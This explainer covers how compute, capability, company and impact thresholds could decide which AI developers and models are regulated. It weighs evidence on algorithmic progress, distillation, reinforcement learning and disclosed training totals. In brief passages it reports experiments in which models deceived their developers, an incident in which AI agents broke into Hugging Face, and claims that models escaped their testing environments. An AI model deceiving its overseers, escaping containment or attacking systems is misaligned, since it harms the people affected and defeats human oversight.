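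Some federal proposals now include rules that apply only to certain companies. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. He had not yet analysed the bill in detail. The legal publication Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. All frontier developers would have to obey its rules, and could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Such a body would supervise whole companies, but the government would still need a test to decide which developers had to join.

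### The California Report's criteria

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a measure that fits the rule's purpose. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups could exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. If it wants to prevent misuse, it could look at models' scores on tests of the relevant abilities. To guard against widespread disruption, it could count users and consider whether people rely on the model for important decisions.

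They then compare the practical qualities of each measure. A developer should know that a rule applies to it early enough to comply, since it can't follow a rule about training data if it finds out only after release that the rule covered it. People also need to agree on how to calculate the measure, and outsiders should be able to check the result. The table applies the timing and checking tests to four kinds of threshold. Its entries for companies reflect ordinary business records.

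| What the threshold measures | Example | When the developer knows | How outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company | Employees or revenue | Usually before training | Staff records and accounts |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Can estimate before training | By monitoring the computers used |
| The model's abilities | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After development | By repeating the test |
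| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | After release | By surveying the market; hard for published weights |

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a law should not rely on training compute alone, partly because compute does not measure how widely people use a model. They suggest it may work best as an initial filter. They consider measures of ability and impact more promising for safety rules, once researchers agree on which tests to trust. They also warn about company thresholds based on usual measures such as head count, but this does not rule out a threshold based on spending on frontier AI.

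### Choosing models by what they can do

A capability threshold, which applies to any model that shows a specified dangerous ability, comes closest to Newsom's idea of judging a system's actual risks. It would not exempt small models for their size, and it would spare large but harmless ones the strictest duties.

If the law required tests only for models with a dangerous ability, a developer would have to run the tests to find out whether the law required them. Transformer concludes that regulators need another threshold to select models for testing. It suggests setting one above the compute used to train the models already known to be safe and testing every model that crosses it. If those models also proved safe, regulators could raise the threshold and wait for the next generation.

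The measure used to select models for testing does not have to be compute. A law could require tests from every company that spends more than a certain amount, or use a cheap preliminary test. Transformer argues that spending on a model predicts its performance less well than compute does, but gives no figures. Testing every model would also end the circularity, but many start-ups could not afford it.

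Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under strict rules, the company has a reason not to look for one. The public currently depends on companies to look. Some abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Researchers still disagree about early experiments in which models deceived their developers, and about whether models would behave that way outside the laboratory. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore want the law to apply before anyone has settled these questions, so that the government can help answer them.

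In November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so a lower number means better predictions. Developers would promise not to pass the limits until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea.

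Perplexity could reduce the circularity, because a developer can calculate it for any language model, even partway through training, without first deciding that the model might be dangerous. It also falls when better algorithms or data improve a model, which a count of operations doesn't reflect. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and reinforcement learning could make a model a better hacker without lowering its perplexity. Companies would also have to use the same test text, and a company could cheat by training on it. Pachocki's proposal includes other measurements, but it is only a proposal for voluntary limits, and it came from a company facing a lawsuit over its safeguards.

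The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as AI improves. This keeps regulators' attention on the newest models, but a model that could help with a biological weapon does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one. The think tank wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on capabilities relevant to particular risks. Such a definition would match the danger more closely, but officials would still need a way to decide which models to test.

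### Combining the rules

Much of the disagreement disappears if different rules can have different triggers. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said in its comments on the draft California report that a policy on algorithmic discrimination concerns different systems and companies from a policy on cyberattacks. Rules on hiring could therefore cover every employer, while a duty to test whether models can help with cyberattacks could cover a few developers. The AI Act already links rules for models with rules for applications. It requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to firms that build on them, which helps those firms meet their own duties for high-risk uses.

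A law can also use compute to decide which companies to regulate, then apply its rules to the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, which they call a sensible intermediate step towards a purely company-based trigger. California's SB 53 partly works this way, since one sufficiently large run makes a company a frontier developer. A company covered this way could not escape supervision by making its next model smaller, as long as its duties applied to all its work and not only its largest models.

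Independent audits could follow the same pattern. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine a company's models, computing hardware and management together, because a model can cause harm before its developer releases it. It also recommends that auditors of the leading companies see confidential information and rely less on the companies' own statements. The contributors include Ball and Ramakrishnan as well as Markus Anderljung and Girish Sastry, who had argued for oversight of the largest training runs. People who disagreed about what should trigger regulation worked on the same design for supervision, though not every contributor endorses every claim.

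California's November recommendations, none of which had become law by early December, would tie compute rules more closely to company rules. They would let the state limit how much computing power a company may use to have AI systems do AI research, according to podcast host Rob Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Because the limit would apply to the company's total, it could restrain thousands of small experiments that involve no large training run. Companies would also have to disclose how much computing power they used for this research, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Officials would need to separate automated research from ordinary work, which is difficult when the same AI agent writes code for both products and training experiments.

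A training cap is much harder than a reporting requirement to combine with regulating applications or companies. Someone who prefers to regulate applications can accept a duty to report large runs, because the developer may still complete the run and others may still find good uses for the model. Company supervision is also compatible with runs of any size. A cap would forbid a large run before the model had any uses, however well the company managed its risks, so supporters of a cap have to show that waiting for evidence from tests or use would be too dangerous.

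## Does training compute still predict dangerous capability?

Training caps and testing filters both assume that larger training runs are more likely to produce dangerous models. Hooker (2024) challenged that assumption in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expected the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the 2023 American executive order to fail.

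### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker's clearest evidence came from comparisons of language models. Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi with 180 billion parameters, did much worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, easily beat BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of its parameters. Hooker also examined two years of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and found that the best model with fewer than 13 billion parameters outscored more and more of the larger ones.

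These comparisons count parameters, which are a poor guide to compute, so a small model that beats BLOOM has not necessarily used less compute. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 operations, about a fifth as many, so that example does support Hooker. But BLOOM's developers used only 366 billion tokens, or 3.9 × 10^23 operations, so Llama 3 8B took nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM despite being far smaller.

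The leaderboard comparison also favours the small models, because it matches the best of them against every large one, including the failures. It shows that the two groups overlap, which can happen even when compute and performance are strongly related on average. The models also came out at different times, with Falcon released seven months before Llama 3 and BLOOM nearly two years before Aya. Aya came from Cohere, the company that ran Hooker's laboratory.

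Hooker also objected that no law had explained why its threshold was 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number. She accepted that larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more rare data, which can leak private information, but researchers had observed both effects in models far below either threshold. She argued that the thresholds therefore rested on a belief that larger runs would bring new dangers, even though researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which size.

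Heim and Koessler responded to Hooker by name. They accepted that she had raised relevant challenges, but said she had misjudged the purpose of compute thresholds, which they see as only an initial filter, and had described the existing laws inaccurately.

A filter of this kind only needs to rank models roughly. If a weak model such as Falcon lands above the threshold, its developer pays for some unnecessary tests. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is much more serious, because nobody has to test it. Llama 3 8B beat Falcon, but that does not make it dangerous, so Hooker's examples mostly show the less serious kind of error. Heim and Koessler admitted that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and said that other laws would deal with part of the problem.

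Their reply does not help a training cap, because a cap has no second stage to correct its mistakes. The reply also depends on the most capable models staying near the top of the compute ranking. Several changes in how developers build models have made that less certain since 2024.

### Better algorithms and data

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods or data let developers reach the same result with fewer operations. If engineers remove duplicated and useless text and the model performs just as well after training on half the tokens, they have halved the training compute.

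The most widely cited estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed to reach a given error in predicting text halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold fall each year. The uncertainty range is five to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3. The estimate is based on more than 200 results showing how well models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted standard collections of text.

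Aaron Scher of MIRI, one of the people behind its draft treaty, got a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and measured capability by an index of benchmark scores instead of prediction error. For each score, he traced how the smallest training compute that had achieved it fell over time. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores he thought most informative was 60-fold. He called this a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

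Ho and colleagues measured progress in pre-training, while Scher's benchmark scores also reflect post-training and imitation of stronger models. Reasoning models can score higher by using more compute when they answer, which looks like more efficient training if one counts only training compute. Developers may also have trained their models for the kinds of question in the benchmarks. Scher's figure describes how much less compute a later developer needs to match an existing model, so it does not mean that the best models improve as if they had 60 times more compute each year.

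The table shows what each rate would mean for an ability that first appeared in a model trained with 10^26 operations, if the rate stayed constant.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Time to fall to 10^25 | Compute needed after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | Prediction error on fixed text, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Scher, median | Least compute for a given benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
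| Scher, weighted average | The same | 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

At the fastest rate, an ability that first appears in frontier models would take less than a tenth of GPT-3's training compute to reproduce two years later. That is hard to believe of abilities in general, though it may hold for some narrow ones. Even at the slowest rate, the compute needed would fall close to the EU's threshold in two years.

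A single yearly rate may be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual improvements from 2012 to 2023 in small models. Together these explained less than a tenfold gain, while the rate found by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000 times over the same period. Most of the difference came from switching from an older design to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the run. Small runs therefore gained much less than the 22,000-fold figure suggests. If later improvements follow the same pattern, a developer with little compute will catch up more slowly than the table implies.

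### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student may learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Either way, it trains on worked solutions that the teacher can produce because its developer used a great deal of compute.

DeepSeek's report on R1 describes how the company used the model to produce most of about 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned several smaller models on them. One of these models, which had 7 billion parameters and earlier training in mathematics, solved 55.5% of the problems in a difficult American school math competition on the first attempt. R1 solved 79.8%, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o solved 9.3%.

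The extra training took very little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took 6 × 7 billion parameters × 4 billion tokens, or about 1.7 × 10^20 operations. A single A100 chip running at 40% of its top speed could do that in about 16 days. The formula leaves out the compute used to train R1, so the student's total is a poor guide to where its ability came from.

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, and it solved 47% of the problems. A model of the same size distilled from R1 solved 72.6%. A small developer could therefore gain more by training on a strong model's outputs than by repeating part of the work that produced that model.

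Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it is consistent with the view that new abilities will usually appear first in large runs. But those abilities can then reach small models within weeks, far sooner than the general rate of algorithmic progress would suggest. DeepSeek's evidence is about mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. It doesn't show how well a small model would learn from a stronger one to plan a long cyberattack or help with a laboratory experiment.

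### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, so the model can improve without a stronger one to copy. This works best when success is easy to check, for example by testing whether code runs correctly or whether an agent has gained access to a computer.

Training a model on its own attempts at problems takes about two operations per parameter for each token it generates, and about six more to train on that token. If a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 100 attempts at each of a million problems, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, it generates a trillion tokens. Generating and training on them takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the American threshold. A training stage of that size could change what the model can do while adding little to its total training compute.

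In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training compute. The most fine-tuning they knew of for a language model took about 14% as much compute as its pre-training, and they saw no empirical basis for adding fine-tuning to the total, because the scaling laws describe pre-training. Fine-tuning's share has since grown. When the AI company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart in which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pre-training. Counting only pre-training would have left out about half of that model's training compute.

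Adding the compute used for pre-training and reinforcement learning gives a more complete total, but not necessarily a better predictor of dangerous capability. Pre-training on varied text tends to improve many abilities at once, whereas reinforcement learning can concentrate on a few. Two developers could start with the same pre-trained model and use the same amount of further compute, one to train it on poetry and the other to train it on breaking into software. The second model would be far more dangerous, even though the total compute was the same for both.

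### Compute used after training

A trained model can also do better if it uses more inference compute. It may write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and choose the best. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 50 attempts give it a 92% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise a success, which is easy when the task is to open a locked computer account and much harder when it is to design a new pathogen. Software can also connect the model to tools and memory, or let many copies divide up a task, as the agents did in the Hugging Face attack.

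*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, because of these methods and the compression of capable models onto ordinary computers. In its example, an ability takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if the model can do much more work at inference. The example is not an experimental result, and the paper mainly classifies ways to govern inference. Ansari still considers training thresholds necessary as a first screen, but not sufficient.

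In California's June 2025 report, experts wrote that the industry had moved towards systems that solve complex problems and benefit from more time to process information, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. They also cited a test in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reportedly outperformed 94% of virologists.

When capability depends on inference compute, a single test result is not enough to rank a model, because a model that looks harmless with a small inference budget may be dangerous with a large one. Training compute still matters because the starting model affects how much additional inference compute achieves, but it no longer predicts how capable a well-funded user can make the model. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could also keep a capable model's training compute below a threshold.

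### A newer model with a smaller training run

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, even though it was more capable in most respects. OpenAI had found that it could get more from reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run. Scaling up post-training on a smaller model was also faster, which mattered because OpenAI had competitors to keep up with.

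OpenAI has not published either total, so this is an estimate. If the estimate is right, the exception is important because the two models came from the same company within six months, so differences between developers or several years of better algorithms cannot explain it. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again, once OpenAI had expanded reinforcement learning enough to make larger models worthwhile.

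Both models were almost certainly trained with more than 10^25 operations, so the EU's threshold would have covered both. A threshold between their two totals would have covered the older, weaker model and missed the newer one. Compute can still separate frontier models from the thousands of models trained with far less, but it poorly predicts which frontier model is the most dangerous.

### Anthropic's disclosure

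On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. backslashN's forum post apparently quoted this statement. McCandlish was one of the lead researchers on a 2020 paper that made scaling laws widely known.

If he is right, most of the year's new models from Anthropic, one of the leading companies, fall below the threshold that California, New York and Illinois chose to identify frontier models. One or more could still be above it, and a single such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer in California. Even then, the duty to publish a report at release would not cover the smaller models, because it applies to new frontier models.

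*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, had warned that the threshold would eventually cover too many developers. McCandlish's statement suggests that a threshold can instead become too high to cover a leading company's models, even as computing gets cheaper.

The disclosure leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge it. McCandlish did not name the models. Anthropic sells small, cheap models as well as its flagships, so a statement about "most" of them could be true even if every flagship had used more than 10^26 operations. He also gave no totals. The models could have used 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the state laws' threshold, or a tenth of that, which is below the European threshold.

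He also did not explain how Anthropic counts training operations. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is below the threshold if only pre-training counts, but above it under California's rule, which includes the developer's later training. The result could also depend on whether Anthropic included failed attempts during reinforcement learning, or the operations used to generate training data with other models.

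Finally, nobody outside the company has checked the figure, which is normal. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Anthropic also had an interest in low totals, which help its argument for a threshold of 10^25. That doesn't make the statement false, and McCandlish was far better placed to know the totals than any outside analyst.

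Four days earlier, David Sacks had put leading models at about 10^27 operations. That is at least ten times as much, and estimates of training compute are not usually off by nearly that much. Different ways of counting would explain the gap only in an extreme case. If a Claude model used just under 10^26 operations in pre-training, its later training would have to use more than nine times as much for the total to reach Sacks's figure.

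Sacks and McCandlish may have been talking about different models. Sacks could have meant the largest runs at other companies, or a Claude flagship that falls outside McCandlish's "most". Both figures could then be correct, and frontier developers might differ tenfold in how much compute they use. Or Sacks's round number may be too high. Neither man gave enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

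### The California review

McCandlish also said a California review had found that the 10^26 threshold alone did not cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. He was probably referring to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, by the state's Government Operations Agency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates the report to 16 November. The governor's office presented it two days later in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which says that models had escaped their testing environments in dozens of recent incidents.

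The governor's list of the main recommendations includes wider incident reporting and independent testing during training, but no change to the compute threshold. The list supports McCandlish's broader point that the law has gaps, but doesn't show that the threshold causes them.

California has another review under way. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology, as part of its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* work, to make recommendations on the definition of a frontier model. The first set is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, so this review is a less likely source for a statement in early December. The expert report of June 2025 came out a year before the attack, so it cannot be the review he meant.

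One of two possible explanations for the finding McCandlish describes is that the models in the attack were trained with less than 10^26 operations. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers only frontier models, so it would exclude an attack by a smaller model even if the same company had trained a larger one. If the models were below that threshold, this would be strong evidence against it, because they took part in one of the most serious AI incidents so far. OpenAI has not published the compute totals needed to check this.

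The other possible cause, unrelated to compute, is that the break-in did too little harm to count as a critical safety incident. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) reports that Newsom asked the agencies in September how to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Wiblin explains that the agencies' plan would require companies to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one. Jefferson Public Radio adds that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

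The two causes call for different remedies. A lower threshold would bring smaller models under the law, but a break-in that injured nobody might still not count as a reportable incident. Widening the definition of an incident would not bring in a model too small for the law to cover. Only the first cause, the model's size, would be evidence about how well compute predicts danger.

### Within a year, across years and between developers

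Much of the dispute comes from treating three separate predictions as one, although the evidence differs for each. Compute might predict which of this year's models are the most capable, what a run of a given size will produce in later years, or whether two companies that use the same amount will get similar results.

Among models trained in the same year, training compute still predicts which are more capable if the differences in compute are large. Developers have access to many of the same published methods, and scaling laws predict that a run a thousand times larger will have a much lower error. Meta's successful forecast for Llama 3 is good evidence for this within one company. The prediction fails when one model used only a few times more compute than another, because differences in post-training can reverse the order, as they probably did with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Compute is therefore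 reliable enough for a filter set well below the frontier, but there is little support for one set close to it, where a model slightly under the threshold may be more dangerous than those above.

The training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls over time. Every estimate of algorithmic progress shows this decline, and distillation can speed it up, but researchers disagree about the rate. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, abilities first seen at ten times a regulatory threshold would begin to appear below it after about two years. At Scher's rates, this would take less than a year.

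The comparison between developers is the least settled. Llama 3 8B did better than Falcon with a fifth of the compute, but it was also released later. If the figures from McCandlish and Sacks are both right, some leading companies need far less compute than others to compete, and a threshold would favour the more efficient ones for reasons unrelated to safety. If Sacks's figure is too high, or if McCandlish's "most" excludes flagship models, the difference could be small.

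Nearly all of this evidence concerns prediction error or general benchmarks. Dangerous abilities may not follow the same pattern, particularly when developers use reinforcement learning to improve some skills and safety training to suppress others. For example, a model could rank high in mathematics but not in hacking.

Developers could settle much of this by publishing a few facts about each model, including the operations used in pre-training and in post-training, with failed attempts and generated data listed separately, and the name of any teacher model. They would also all need to report results on the same tests of dangerous abilities, at several levels of inference compute. A regulator could then compare companies directly, and repeating the tests every year would show how quickly the compute needed for each ability was falling. Developers would have to include internal research models,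 since the Hugging Face attack came mainly from one.

Companies could answer the question about California's threshold by disclosing much less. OpenAI could publish the compute totals for its research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could name the Claude models that used more than 10^26 operations. Some companies may object that exact totals would reveal their methods to competitors. They could give the details to a regulator in confidence and publish only a range, such as 3 × 10^25 to 10^26.

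According to Wiblin, California's plan would require companies to report every quarter how they divided their computing power. This company-wide breakdown would show whether the reported training runs were plausible, but it would not give the total for any one model.

Outsiders could check a company's compute totals against cloud billing records or, as Ansari notes in the hardware paper, against counters in Nvidia's H100 chips that track the chips' operations. The counters were built to find faults, and someone with access to the chip's control software could interfere with them, so they would be more useful for confirming an honest company's figures than for catching a dishonest company.

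## How a threshold can be set and revised

A compute threshold that is too low makes developers of harmless models do unnecessary work, while one that is too high leaves dangerous models without required testing. Raising the threshold reduces the first error but increases the second, so the best level depends on how much harm each error does.

The cost of covering a harmless model depends on what the law requires. As a hypothetical example, suppose a lower threshold would cover 50 more models, one of which might cause $1 billion in damage that the law could prevent. If the law only requires tests, at $1 million per model, covering the extra models costs $50 million. That is worth paying if there is more than a 5% chance that one of them is dangerous. If the law bans the models, and each would have been worth $100 million to society, the cost is $5 billion, more than the damage the ban could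 prevent. This example shows why Heim and Koessler say that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold.

People who fear a much larger disaster can still defend a ban at a low threshold. If the damage could reach $1 trillion, a 0.5% chance of it would be enough to justify the cost of the same ban. MIRI, which fears human extinction, would ban training above 10^24 operations.

### Above, at or below the frontier

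Heim and Koessler describe three places where a regulator could put a threshold. Their figures date from July 2024, when they placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

A threshold set above the frontier covers only models larger than any before them. These are the most likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen, and there are few enough for regulators to study each one closely. The 2023 American executive order took this approach, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Such a threshold doesn't cover models already in use, which may also be dangerous.

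The EU set its threshold at the frontier, at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which also covered the leading models of the time. Some of those models showed possible early signs of dangerous abilities. Some developers had reported that their models were not dangerous, but a government might want to check those reports.

A threshold below the frontier, which meant 10^24 FLOP in 2024, gives the widest margin of safety but also covers the largest number of harmless models. Heim and Koessler considered this very cautious at the time, but thought it could become reasonable later if society adapted too slowly to more capable models.

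A threshold can move from one of these positions to another without anyone changing the number. California adopted the existing figure of 10^26 operations in 2025. If David Sacks is right that leading models now use about 10^27 operations, California's threshold is below the frontier. If most leading models resemble the Claude models that Sam McCandlish described, it is still at or above the frontier.

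In 2025 Erben and colleagues, including Heim, advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they thought 10^25 also covered older models that probably posed no systemic risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites April 2025 estimates of about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. By those estimates, the existing threshold covered more models than Erben and colleagues wanted and the recommended one covered fewer, though the number above 10^26 was likely to grow quickly.

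Regulators also have to allow for what developers do after pre-training. Heim and Koessler say a regulator should set the threshold by looking at finished products such as ChatGPT. It could then lower it by about a factor of ten to account for future improvements in post-training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that models with published weights may need a lower threshold for some duties, since other people can train them further and the developer cannot recall them.

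A law can also set several thresholds, with heavier duties at each higher one. The same article describes an American proposal from 2024, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers of smaller models would have had to register them and run standard tests, while developers of larger ones would have needed a safety plan and a permit. Under such a law, the developer of a harmless model just above the lowest threshold would have only light duties.

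### Which operations count

The same training run can be above or below 10^25 operations, depending on which operations the law counts. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, while the European Commission also counts post-training and the generation of training data.

Erben and colleagues propose a rule between these two. They would count an operation if it directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state.

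The Go program AlphaGo Zero shows why Erben and colleagues want the second condition, since its search for each move took about 540 times as many operations as training on that move. They count the search because it relied on the current version of the network, and the resulting positions would have been much less useful for training a different one.

If training a language model on its own attempts at problems used compute in the same proportions, a developer that counted only the parameter updates would report 2 × 10^22 operations for a run that used about 1.1 × 10^25. The run would exceed the EU's threshold, but the reported figure would be far below it.

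Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, is harder to classify. Erben and colleagues leave it out of the count because developers can reuse it for many models, just as they reuse text written by people. An auditor would also struggle to tell whether a dataset contained synthetic data and which model had produced it. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

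Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. An older model uses another 2 × 10^24 to write part of the training data. The three counting rules give different totals.

| Counting rule | What it includes | Total | Above 10^25? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heim and Koessler | Pre-training | 7 × 10^24 | No |
| Erben and colleagues | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^24 | No |
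| European Commission | Both of these and synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

Counting the compute used by helper models raises a similar problem. To improve its Tülu 405B model, the Allen Institute for AI had several models answer the same prompts and another model grade the answers. It then trained Tülu on pairs of better and worse answers, using an earlier copy of Tülu for comparison. Erben and colleagues propose a rule that would exclude the compute used to produce the answers and grades, because other developers could reuse them, but include the compute used for the comparison, which is useful only for training Tülu.

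The comparison and the training that used it took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the model's original training. Tülu's average test score rose only slightly, from 58.2 to 61.2. But Erben and colleagues warn that methods that use so little compute can improve particular abilities much more, and they would let a regulator demand details of a method even when it used very little compute.

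Nobody has a good way to count the compute used to train models that help train other models. If a law added a teacher model's whole training run to the total of every model that learned from it, a small model fine-tuned on a single chip could cross the threshold. If the law added none of that compute, a distilled model could stay below the threshold however capable it became. Erben and colleagues would count only the operations that a finished helper model performs during the new model's training, and only when the helper's output is specific to the new model. They would count the training of both models when two models train each other.

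Developers can also build one model out of several. If ten models are each trained with 10^25 operations, the total is 10^26, but Erben and colleagues would record the combined model at 10^25, the number of operations used to train its largest part. They reason that combining models mostly brings together abilities that the parts already have. They concede that a developer could exploit this rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

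Even when everyone agrees on what to count, two ways of measuring it can disagree. Suppose an estimate from the model's design gives 8 × 10^24 operations and an estimate from the hardware gives 1.12 × 10^25, a typical gap of 1.4 times. Erben and colleagues would have the developer report both figures and use their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product:

√(8 × 10^24 × 1.12 × 10^25) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24

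This model would fall below the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues call the geometric mean the more conservative choice, but a regulator most worried about missing dangerous models would use the higher estimate.

They would also let developers leave out minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. A developer could then count a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations as 9 × 10^24. These differences are small compared with the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds, but they give a developer close to a threshold several lawful ways to stay under it.

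Any exemption also encourages developers to move work into the exempt category. If generating synthetic data did not count, a company could spend less on training and more on generating better examples with another model. Erben and colleagues would therefore count a new training technique by default until someone showed a reason to exclude it. They would not exempt safety training, because the same techniques can make a model more capable.

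### How a fixed threshold drifts

Better training methods steadily change which abilities a fixed threshold covers. If the compute needed for an ability falls by the same factor every year, the amount needed later is:

compute needed after t years = original compute ÷ (yearly factor)^t

The table shows how the number of operations needed for an ability falls over time, starting from 10^26. Researchers disagree about the rate, so one case divides the number by three each year, which is close to the most widely cited estimate, and the other divides it by six.

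| Years later | Compute needed, falling 3 times a year | Compute needed, falling 6 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |

After two years at the slower rate, training a model with the ability would take one-ninth of the compute set by California's threshold, but still slightly more than the EU's. At the faster rate, a developer could train such a model with less compute than the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

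A legislature could lower the threshold at the same pace, but the threshold would then cover much smaller developers. At the slower rate, an ability that required a $140 million training run in 2024 would require a run costing about $16 million two years later at 2024 prices, or about $8 million if chip prices had kept falling at their usual pace. At the faster rate, the run would cost about $2 million.

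A lower threshold also covers more models. At the end of 2023, the database that Kumar and Manning used listed four models above 10^25 operations, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. It includes only models notable for reasons such as high cost or wide use, so the true numbers were probably higher, especially for smaller models. A lower threshold would also cover old models that nobody considers dangerous, unless the law applied only to models trained after a certain date.

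Erben and colleagues argue that whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. If a regulator wants early warning of new abilities, it needs to see only the largest models, and it can raise the threshold as those models grow. If it wants to cover every model with a certain ability, it has to lower the threshold as methods improve. Erben and colleagues prefer the first purpose and would lower a threshold only as a last resort. They would use other kinds of regulation for older abilities that have spread to smaller models.

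### Reasons to raise a threshold

Cheaper computing is one reason to raise a threshold, because more developers can afford runs above it and regulators then have more models to examine. But a run of 10^26 operations does not become less dangerous because it costs less. Heim and Koessler point out that raising the threshold for this reason means accepting more risk in return for a lighter burden.

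Experience can provide a better reason to raise a threshold. Regulators now cover some models because nobody knows whether they are dangerous. If repeated tests show that models of a certain size pose little risk, covering them wastes effort. Society may also learn to cope with a model's dangerous abilities, for instance when defenders use the same models as attackers to find and repair software flaws. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall. A regulator might lower it more slowly, leave it alone or raise it.

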